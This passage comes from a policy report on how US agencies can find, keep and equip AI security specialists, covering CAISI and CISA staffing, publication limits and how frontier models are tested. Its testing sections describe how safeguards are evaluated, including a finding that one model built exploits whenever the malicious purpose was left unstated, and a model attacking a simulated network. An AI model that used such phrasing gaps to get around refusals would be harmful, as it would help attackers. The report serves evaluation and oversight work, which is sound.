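The institute considered which of these groups would be needed in seven imagined crises that it finds plausible within two to five years. In one, hackers steal the weights of a model that is good at biological design and spread them online. The government would need evaluators to judge how dangerous the model is and adversarial-defense experts to prevent further thefts. In another, grid operators suspect that a hostile state has planted a backdoor in the AI that defends their network. Responding would require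 six of the eight groups, because the experts would have to find the backdoor while keeping the power on.

The responses to all seven hypothetical cases include model evaluators, but none include application-layer specialists. An agency that can track only one kind of expert should probably start with evaluators. Seven cases are too few to rank the other groups, and the institute warns that real crises may look quite different.

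An inventory is cheap and needs no new law. It finds only people who already work for the government, though.

### A reserve corps

The most ambitious of the six proposals is a national AI reserve corps, the only one that the Institute for Law & AI thinks might be enough by itself. The government would recruit specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits, give them security clearances, and let them return to their usual jobs until it needed them. Members would serve for short periods as special government employees, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists, and would take part in regular joint exercises. The exercises matter because, in a crisis, AI experts would have to work with biologists, emergency officials and power-grid operators they might otherwise never have met.

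A reserve doesn't have to make hiring or clearances faster, because its members complete both before a crisis. If the engineer had applied to such a corps in January 2025, hiring and a Top Secret clearance, run in parallel, would have taken the 13 months estimated earlier and ended in February 2026. That is two months before Anthropic began giving selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. An agency could have called her up within days of the model releases in June, as long as the work did not affect her own employer.

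The institute suggests four hosts for the corps and leaves the choice to the government. The White House is closest to the officials who make decisions and could send members to whichever agency needed them, but basing the corps there would expose it to political pressure and to a change of president. The Energy Department has laboratories with cleared scientists, secure facilities and powerful computers, which would suit crises involving nuclear or other weapons. The Department of Homeland Security includes CISA, which has contacts in power companies, hospitals and banks. But CISA has struggled to fill its vacancies, and the department disbanded its AI safety advisory board in March 2025. NIST has CAISI, whose testers are well placed to choose other testers, but CAISI mainly does unclassified work.

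The Energy Department looks like the best of the four to host a general reserve, because it already brings outside scientists into classified work. A corps meant mainly to respond to attacks on infrastructure would fit better in Homeland Security.

The Trump administration has begun to set up a reserve through OPM instead. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave OPM 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. That period ended on October 3. The memorandum required OPM to coordinate with the secretary of homeland security and consult the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. It set no size for the reserve and no deadline for having members ready.

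On December 1, OPM published a draft recruiting website for the reserve and quickly took it down. A spokesperson said staff had published it in error. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) describes the draft from screenshots obtained by The Washington Sun. Members would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, including on where advanced models fail. They would probably be special government employees, as in the institute's plan.

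The draft differs from the institute's plan in ways that could limit who joins. The institute wanted reservists to be paid, but the draft describes them as volunteers, and a lawyer quoted in the story discusses the roles as unpaid. Applicants must also be US citizens with security clearances. If they need a clearance before they apply, the reserve will mostly attract former officials and employees of defense contractors, and the San Francisco engineer won't qualify. She could join if OPM sponsors clearances for new members, but only after the usual wait.

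The reserve may also be short-lived. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in June that Congress had neither funded it nor established it in law, so a later president could end it. The group wants Congress to charter a reserve of experts with security clearances in the annual defense authorization act, and to fund that reserve.

### Contracts ready for a crisis

An agency can also pay for experts without hiring them. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that agencies find out which of their existing contractors have AI security experts, add clauses to future contracts that require help in a crisis, and pay some experts a retainer to remain available. Agencies could also sign "indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity" contracts with several firms in advance, which set the general terms and let agencies order specific work when they need it. If the firms keep experts with security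 clearances on staff, work can start soon after an order.

Contracts avoid much of the hiring process and ethics review. The institute considers federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and the RAND Corporation, the easiest place to start. They already work with agencies and employ many citizens with security clearances. However, they can't supply enough specialists alone, and fewer of their staff have worked directly on the newest models than at the leading AI companies. A new flexible contract also takes a long time to set up, so an agency can't wait until an emergency to begin.

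### New authority, faster clearances and better recruiters

The existing hiring routes have different gaps, and Congress could close them with a single authority that lets agencies hire AI security specialists in a crisis, from any employer and for any kind of work. OPM could do part of this sooner by creating a Schedule A exception for such hires. The Institute for Law & AI also suggests opening IPA loans to companies that employ AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence. The engineer's company could then lend her to CAISI and keep paying her while she did the same work as CAISI's own testers, but the company would also have an employee inside the agency that judges its products.

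The institute proposes a fast-track clearance process that the government could open during a crisis, with money for more investigators. Agencies would check a candidate's suitability for federal employment and investigate her for a clearance at the same time. They would also accept each other's clearances more readily and issue more interim ones. They would follow common guidelines on past drug use, which might include a shorter period of inquiry or more waivers for people with critical skills who pose little risk.

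These changes would have helped people like the roughly 250 CISA recruits who were waiting for clearances in September 2026. Agencies could make many of the changes without a new law. The changes would not affect pay, and most noncitizens would still be unable to do classified work.

Hiring faster also requires recruiters who can recognize a good candidate. The institute wants Congress to pay for recruiters who know the field, training for existing hiring staff, and lasting contacts with places where AI experts work. In 2024, the Biden administration announced a four-month pilot to train federal hiring staff in recruiting technologists, and its budget proposal for 2025 included $5 million for technical recruiting at OPM, according to *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*.

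Jennifer Anastasoff runs the Tech Talent Project, a nonprofit that helps governments recruit technologists. She has proposed testing agencies on whether they could hire a willing candidate within two months. The institute estimates that most agencies would fail this test, even with expedited hiring. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* reported in November 2026 that about 11,000 technologists had told the Tech Talent Project they were interested in government work.

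### What the Tech Force has delivered

The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, shows how much a large recruiting program can speed up hiring. It hires early-career technologists for two years, after which they can stay in government or move to industry. Its goal is 1,000 recruits by the end of 2026. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said about 500 engineers had started work by November 17 (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) gives the same figure.

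OPM had hired roughly 200 people by May, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June, and agencies brought in nearly 90 a month from then until mid-November. To have 1,000 people at work by December 31, they would need to bring in another 500 in about six weeks, nearly four times that pace. The goal is easier to meet if OPM counts everyone who has accepted a job, including those who haven't started.

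OPM tried to save time by screening applicants once and sending several agencies the same list of qualified people, called a shared certificate. In the spring of 2026 it offered agencies just over 700 Tech Force candidates this way, according to a FedScoop story reposted as The Jackpot's *OPM Is Floating Hundreds of Tech Force Candidates to Agencies*. Each agency still had to make its own offers and onboard its own hires. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* argues that in true pooled hiring, agencies also assess and interview candidates together and make offers on the same short schedule. It considers the Tech Force better marketed than earlier efforts but not truly pooled.

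At a job fair in the fall of 2023, 32 agencies promoted about 100 jobs to 4,500 prospective applicants, which led to more than 100 hires, according to the Biden administration's progress report. At fairs in this series, some agencies made tentative offers on the spot. The Tech Force is much larger, but agencies could use the same method to hire a few dozen model testers.

Other delays came from rules and procedures that the Tech Force did not change. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding recruits still took a long time. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal program that reviews the security of cloud services, wrote in August that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring for the Tech Force difficult, as FedScoop reported.

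It is unclear how many of the 500 engineers went to security agencies, because FedScoop's report of Kupor's figure doesn't break it down by agency. OPM's launch announcement lists Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security among the participating departments, so recruits could have gone to CAISI, the national laboratories or CISA. The Pentagon started its own track, War Force, at the end of June 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). It also offers young recruits two-year terms (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*).

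President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, directed OPM to expand the Tech Force's hiring and placement of cybersecurity specialists. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the order did little to address the wider shortage of AI talent. On December 9, the administration announced that it was recruiting software engineers through the Tech Force to find weaknesses in government systems and build defenses that use AI (Curi, 2026, *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems*). These engineers could help CISA protect federal networks, but judging an unreleased frontier model requires different experience, which few people have early in their careers.

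In June, Congress was considering ways to extend the program. A House draft of the 2027 defense authorization act included a pilot that would bring the Tech Force into the Pentagon and judge candidates by their skills more than their degrees. That would help the self-taught Navy technician in the earlier example, though pay and clearances would remain obstacles.

### The remedies compared

Costs in the table are rough comparisons where no figure appears. "Speed" includes the time to set up a remedy and the time to bring someone in.

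| Remedy | Speed | Cost to government | Legal change needed | Obstacle removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA loans | 3 to 6 months, up to a year | Nothing to full salary, by agreement | None | Pay gap for nonprofit and university staff |
| Expert and consultant appointments | Possibly fast, but internal reviews add time | Nothing if the expert waives pay; otherwise federal pay | None | Pay gap for company staff whose employers keep paying them |
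| Schedule A | Weeks or months | Full federal salary | None; OPM can add exceptions | Formal competition |
| Skills inventory | Relatively quick | Low | None | Agencies not knowing whom they employ |
| Reserve corps | Over a year to build, then days to call up | High | None to start; an act of Congress for lasting funds and job protection | Hiring and clearance delays during a crisis |
| Retainer contracts | Slow to set up, then days or weeks | Retainers plus payment for work | None | Hiring delays and much of the ethics review |
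| New hiring authority | Slow through Congress, faster through OPM | Depends on pay terms | Act of Congress or OPM approval | Limits on employers and types of work |
| Faster clearances | Could save months per person | Moderate, mainly for investigators | Mostly changes in agency practice | Clearance delays |
| Technical recruiters | Months to hire or train | Moderate | None, but Congress must provide money | Poor screening and slow selection |
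| Tech Force | About 500 people at work after 11 months | Full federal salary | None | Separate searches for early-career engineers |

An outside expert can start work within days only if the agency has prepared before the crisis. The agency could join a reserve, sign retainer contracts, or use existing hiring routes to appoint people who get security clearances and then stay on call. Under existing law, and without waiting for a reserve, it could also list its own experts, arrange to borrow staff from nonprofits such as METR, and start the clearance process for the people it would most want to call. Specialists at the leading AI companies are the hardest to bring in, and borrowing them raises the most serious objection to these plans.

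### Specialists on loan from AI companies

A specialist who expects to return to an AI company may favor it, even without meaning to. She could play down a dangerous result, recommend a rule that suits the company, or learn something useful about a competitor. Few people will sell their shares to prevent this if they are joining for only a few weeks. The Institute for Law & AI argues that people on short appointments have fewer chances to act on a conflict of interest, but concedes that officials also have fewer chances to correct one when events are moving fast.

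The Army has faced this objection. Its Detachment 201 makes technology executives part-time officers in the Army Reserve, and the technology chiefs of Palantir and Meta were early members. In June 2026 the Army added three more executives, who came from Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill and, formerly, Reddit (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reported that ethics watchdogs wanted answers about the executives' conflicts of interest.

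Under a safeguard on OPM's draft website, members of the reserve would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. This would prevent the most obvious abuse, but if an Anthropic model caused alarm, Anthropic's engineers, who know it best, could not advise on it. Engineers from OpenAI or Google might know enough to help, but their employers could gain if the government restricted a competitor. That leaves testers from nonprofits, universities and research centers, and there are not many of them.

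An agency can still question the developer's engineers without making them officials. It could treat their answers about how a model works as the company's account, then have people with no stake in the company run the tests and write the assessment. Under existing rules, experts and consultants can't make final policy decisions, and neither they nor people on IPA loans can supervise federal employees. A biased expert could still influence a decision through her advice, so permanent staff need to know enough to challenge it.

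Companies might also refuse to release specialists when the government needs them most. An attack that uses a company's model would keep that company's security staff busy, and its competitors might need their own people to check for the same weakness. One expert told the institute that academics sometimes struggle to get leave from their universities for an IPA loan, even in ordinary times. A lender can end such a loan at any time, although OPM advises giving 30 days' notice where possible.

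Job protection like that of military reservists would let specialists answer a government call without losing their jobs. Contracts with crisis clauses would also commit employers to releasing them. The government could recruit each kind of expert from many organizations, so that a single refusal wouldn't leave it without that expertise. But a company that needs its engineer could still discourage her from volunteering, or offer her good reasons to stay, without breaking any rule.

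Some critics think the reserve distracts from the need for permanent staff. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called temporary outside advisers a "band aid," according to Wolfram, while the administration was pushing thousands of technology workers out of federal jobs. A reserve can add specialists in an emergency, but agencies need permanent staff to notice it and decide whom to call. OPM was still working with ethics officials on the reserve's conflict-of-interest rules when it published the draft website. Wolfram's account of the draft doesn't mention any requirement that employers release members when the government calls them up.

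## What keeps specialists in post and free to report what they find?

An agency's staff can check outside advisers only if they stay long enough to learn the job and are allowed to report what they find. In 2026, neither condition was assured at CAISI or CISA.

### Two departures at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which attributes the move partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. At the time, the Pentagon was trying to cut the company off as a supply chain risk.

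The Commerce Department's account was milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department's statements in Mitchell's story don't mention a conflict of interest, though Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models.

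The new choice was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But in April the Commerce Department had announced Fall as "the next Director", and nothing in its statement suggested a short term. Quartz (2026) noted that nobody gave a reason for his departure. Relying on press reports, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with China, later wrote that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns.

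Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of CAISI while continuing to run NIST. Commerce expected to name a permanent director in the "coming weeks", but CAISI still didn't have one on November 8, almost 16 weeks later.

CAISI's testing seems to have continued through these departures. On May 5, less than two weeks after news of Burns's removal, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing as before. Three days after Fall resigned, CAISI published an assessment of a Chinese model released a week earlier.

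The effect on staff is harder to trace. ABC News mentions departures from CAISI but gives no number, and the published accounts don't connect any of them to the changes in leadership. Burns's removal probably made recruiting harder, because it showed engineers at AI companies that their employer's quarrel with the government could end an appointment at CAISI within a week. But CAISI has published no figures on applications or resignations that would show how many people were deterred.

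### The order to stop publishing

In June, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out the president's June 2 executive order. Officials expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction on June 9, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the Journal's story.

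The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The June order had also changed who controls test results. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills, and it let the NSA director decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. A CAISI report on a model assessed this way could have made public what the NSA wanted to keep secret. Some officials, however, believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, people familiar with the matter told the Journal.

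In May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation, according to Transformer.

CAISI's reports did resume, at least for Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long. It is dated July 8 but cites Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so CAISI must have finished it on July 17 or later. On July 23, CAISI (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

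The GLM-5.2 report lists scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the text of the Kimi K3 assessment refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and gives their results as averages. The difference could reflect a tighter rule on publication or just the format of a short preliminary report.

In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That can't be true of the whole period since June, because CAISI published two reports on Chinese models in that time. Perhaps the June instruction applied mainly to American models, or officials relaxed it in July, or CAISI stopped publishing again after updating the Kimi K3 assessment on August 12. The accounts of the instruction don't describe its scope precisely enough to tell.

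The rules for the government's wider testing program are also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

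### What publication gives away

The case for secrecy is strongest before a model is public. Suppose CAISI finds, a month before release, that a certain way of phrasing requests gets the model to write working exploits. Publishing the finding would give attackers the method before the developer could fix the problem.

The GLM-5.2 report contains a somewhat similar finding. The model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without stating one. An attacker who read this would know to leave the purpose out. The report did little harm, though, because Z.ai had already released the model's weights, so anyone could have discovered the same thing or removed the safeguards altogether.

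Publishing scores reveals much less to attackers than publishing methods. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. A hacker would learn from these figures that Mythos Preview is the best tool of the three, which Anthropic had in effect already said when it held the model back.

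CAISI can also publish a score without publishing the test. It kept several tests in the GLM-5.2 report private, including a set of 30 malicious requests and a software-engineering test it wrote itself. Keeping them private makes the results harder for an attacker to use. It also stops developers from training their models on the questions, which would make the scores unreliable.

Some results should probably stay classified even if only the scores would be published. If the NSA builds a test around the methods of a particular foreign hacking group, the existence of the test could reveal what the agency knows about that group. The same goes for a test of nuclear knowledge that draws on secret weapons designs. But the need to classify certain tests doesn't justify halting all of CAISI's unclassified reports.

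### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can find mistakes in a published assessment. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own software-engineering test the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI described its setup in detail, so readers can judge how much to trust that result. It disclosed, for example, that its scores on one popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and computing budget. If a secret assessment had the same tendency, a cabinet secretary might act on it before anyone outside government could notice.

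Published reports also reach people who can't see classified ones. A rural hospital or a local water company has few or no employees with security clearances. Since June, CISA has had to help such organizations obtain defensive AI tools, and an unclassified report on what attackers can now do is the easiest thing to send them. Other federal agencies lose less from a halt in publication, as long as CAISI keeps sharing its results inside government.

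Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took up the argument for openness in a June 30 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Office of Senator Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes the full text. Budd asked the administration only to allow publication "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help later researchers and strengthen the American companies and groups that build and test models. He also pointed to CAISI's published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helps businesses avoid unsafe products. He welcomed the NSA's part in testing and wanted it to work with CAISI.

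Khanna went further in his letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published on August 13. By then CAISI had published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but Khanna was concerned about what they left out. Under the president's 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited press reports that CAISI no longer published such findings. The GLM-5.2 report fits his complaint, since it covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards but has no section on censorship.

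The administration's stated worry about misuse doesn't explain this omission very well, because a finding that a Chinese model repeats propaganda is of little use to a hacker. CAISI may have had a more ordinary reason, such as a staff shortage or a decision to concentrate on security. Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and why officials had blocked its reports and removed information about its agreements. He wanted answers by September 1.

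Being allowed to publish probably helps keep specialists too, though none of the accounts of the June halt measures this. AI researchers build their reputations largely on work that others can read. An engineer who spends two years at CAISI and can't publish anything will have little to show her next employer, and she has already accepted a lower salary to be there. This may matter less to people who came for the classified work, since they gave up publishing when they took the job.

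Secrecy also makes CAISI harder to judge. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found nothing new, or it may have reported problems privately, in which case its testers received no public credit.

### Answering to the White House

Over the same months, the White House drew CAISI closer through a plan to move three of its senior officials there, which Reuters relayed in October, and through informal reporting, which two former officials described in November.

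The White House wanted CAISI's leaders near the people making decisions about AI, and CAISI's testers had good reason to want the same. Transformer found that Fall's office seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June 2026 export controls, but the tests apparently had little influence on the decision to impose them.

No published account identifies a CAISI finding that anyone changed to please the industry, so the critics' worry is still about what the arrangement allows. It has some support, because Cairncross was among the officials who ordered the halt in publication, and under the October plan he would be one of two people to whom CAISI's senior officials report. A tester with an unwelcome result would then need help from someone who had already told her unit to keep its results private.

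An informal arrangement makes such pressure harder to detect. If a formal rule required White House approval of each report, Congress could ask for the rule and a list of the reports the White House had refused. When staff know whom they are expected to please, they may soften a report before anyone asks them to. The White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

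### CISA's losses

CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency never replaced her. The administration also forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. CISA had no Senate-confirmed director, and Trump's nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew early in 2026.

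A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with Chris Krebs, its former director, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. That explains his hostility to the agency but doesn't justify shrinking it. A better argument for a smaller CISA comes from some experts who doubted that it was protecting critical infrastructure effectively even before the cuts. James Lewis, a former American cyber diplomat, thought that a CISA with a lesser role and a focus on cybersecurity was "probably the best that we can expect now".

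The administration then proposed deeper cuts in its budget for the following year, which would have removed as much as $707 million and 766 jobs. Axios describes the job cuts as another quarter of the staff, which implies a base of about 3,000 jobs. CISA had only about 2,200 people left, so many of those jobs were probably already vacant.

Acting director Nick Andersen plans to hire more than 300 people, which would replace only about a quarter of the roughly 1,200 who left. Even excellent new employees won't bring their predecessors' contacts. Someone at a power company who suspects a break-in is more likely to call an official she has worked with for years than a general phone number.

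Some evidence suggests that CISA has lost contacts of this kind. One industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with, and that CISA's staff no longer seemed free to work with industry or coordinate with other agencies as they used to. Another source said Andersen had joined the White House's early calls with technology companies about the new models but had little influence. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy under President Obama, said CISA now lacked "the bench strength" to brief policymakers on how threats were changing. These are the views of a few people, some of them anonymous, and CISA didn't respond to Axios.

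The effect of the losses on CISA's AI work is less clear. The agency had no early access to Mythos. It also had no chief AI officer to press for access, but the published accounts don't give that as the reason. The June order gave CISA a role in building the tests for hacking skills, but those tests are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency still had anyone who could do the work.

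Staff losses don't fully explain CISA's smaller role. The administration put the Treasury in charge of coordinating repairs to software flaws, work in which CISA had been central. Even a fully staffed agency might have lost that responsibility under an unfriendly president.

### What a law would protect

The Commerce Department set up CAISI, and no law requires the department to keep it. Its duties come mainly from department announcements and presidential plans, which officials can change at any time. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) on June 18, 2026, to write the center into law. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it within NIST.

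Under such a law, a commerce secretary could no longer close the center or remove its main duties without Congress's approval. Transformer expects this would help insulate CAISI from political influence and might attract more specialists, who would have less reason to fear that their employer could be closed after an election.

But the law would have done little about the events of April to November, because Burns and Fall both left a center that continued to exist. A related discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would let the commerce secretary appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). To protect a director, Congress would have to set a fixed term and limit the reasons for dismissal. The White House could still informally pressure staff, whichever department employed them.

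Publication would need its own protection. The Action Plan's instruction to publish findings on Chinese censorship "as appropriate" is weak, because officials can always decide that publication isn't appropriate. A law could instead require an unclassified report on each model by a set date, with sensitive details in a classified annex. Obernolte's bill emphasizes confidentiality more. It offers companies voluntary, confidential tests and protects the information they share from public disclosure and from use by regulators, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site. Companies might not cooperate without these protections, but the protections also give them grounds to object to a report.

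The center would also have no power to regulate companies, which could still choose whether to take part in tests, according to the advocacy site Modern Action.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI has received $10 million a year from Congress since fiscal year 2024. It also has a $10 million government loan to spend over two years, which brings its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The full $20 million would be about a third more than that, but Congress would still have to appropriate it, because an authorization doesn't provide money.

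Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered amendments to provide $100 million a year and remove the bill's cap on hiring "critical technical experts", but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Kratsios, speaking for the administration at a House hearing in July, agreed that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted it to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". That would bring in current knowledge, but the center would still need enough long-serving staff to train each new group and remember what the last one had learned.

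Some lawmakers want to move CAISI out of NIST. The Great American AI Act would move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department, where it would license independent organizations to audit AI companies. The draft would also block many state AI laws for three years, which lost it most Democrats' support. Obernolte's bill would only order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST.

Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, two people told Transformer. They fear that Commerce's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with finding fault in American products. The Energy Department's laboratories would help with testing, but each of these departments is also run by a secretary who answers to the president, so officials there could suppress a report too.

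A bill that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released in July takes another approach to independence. It would create a board on AI testing that includes both government members and outside experts. Several officials, including the NSA director and the treasury secretary, would choose the government's members, so no single official would choose them all. However, one secretary would appoint the outside experts, some with ties to AI companies and some without.

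Obernolte's bill has advanced the furthest of these proposals. The last action listed in the American Institute of Physics' tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), is the committee's approval on June 25. The bill still needs to pass the full House and the Senate. If it doesn't pass both before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse.

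## What do specialists need in order to test a frontier model?

Government testers need a suitable version of the model, tasks with answers they can check, enough computing power to run the tasks many times and, for some questions, a classified network.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Few of the results are public, so its reports on Chinese models give the clearest view of its methods.

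### The agreement with the developer

CAISI has agreements with five American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the two oldest. By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated those two to match its new instructions from the commerce secretary.

According to a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026), these memoranda of understanding give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, and the two sides share test results in confidence. The company also waives its terms of service, which normally forbid customers to get around a model's safeguards. Testers have to try to get around those safeguards, and without the waiver the company could close their accounts for it.

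Companies also have secrets to protect from competitors, since a tester may learn what an unreleased model can do and where its safeguards fail. The president's June 2 order therefore makes early access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and what officials may do with the model. The order doesn't specify these rules, and the White House has not published the framework that might do so.

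The order gives agencies up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. That can be enough for testers who have everything ready, as the one-week assessment of Kimi K3 suggests, but it would rarely be enough to design a new test and find experts to check it.

Developers may learn less from the order's tests than from CAISI's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline for responding to them. A company that disagrees with the NSA's judgment of its model has little basis for disputing it, because it can't see the standard. But the program is voluntary, so the company can decline to take part next time.

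### Which version of the model

Testers can get four main grades of access, and each suits a different question.

| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What can an ordinary user get the model to do? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Early version | Would releasing this model create a new danger? | Whether the company's later changes alter the result |
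| Version with safeguards reduced or removed | How much could the model help an attacker who got past them? | How hard it is to get past them |
| Model internals, such as the weights | Why does the model behave as it does, and could someone alter it? | How the finished product behaves with its filters on |

Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse certain requests and by putting separate filters around it that block dangerous questions and answers. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters off. It then tested the safeguards of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters on, as the public gets them. Officials need both kinds of test because they would overestimate what an ordinary user can do if they only saw results with the filters off, and might mistake a dangerous model behind a good filter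 for a harmless one if the filters were always on.

CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place, so even its scores with the filters off may understate what the models can do. UK AISI had more access in 2025, when it tested safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it "helpful-only" versions with some guardrails removed, prototypes of unreleased safeguards and the company's internal policy guidance. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. If a monitor lets a dangerous request through, testers may find the mistake in its reasoning, which is much quicker than guessing from the outside.

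CAISI runs Chinese models with published weights on its own cloud servers, so its questions never reach the developer. It did not test a version of GLM-5.2 altered to stop refusing requests, so its results show how much help an attacker could get just by asking. Someone willing to modify the model would get more.

### Tasks and computing power

A good task resembles what an attacker would do and has a result that a computer can score. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model must build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw. It earns credit for 16 separate achievements, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker likes, so testers can see partial progress.

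Partial scores can hide whether a model can run code of its choice. CAISI and UK AISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench but did not do this on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did it on 20 tasks on average.

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills. Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, nothing happened when the model set off an alarm, and the designers had left a route through. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone first gave it access. The result doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

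Chemistry and biology tasks need to be written by specialists in those fields. CAISI gets some of these tasks from outside, through research agreements with groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio that give it access to private tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published a chemistry test called DualChem, meant to help agencies judge the risk from a model, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

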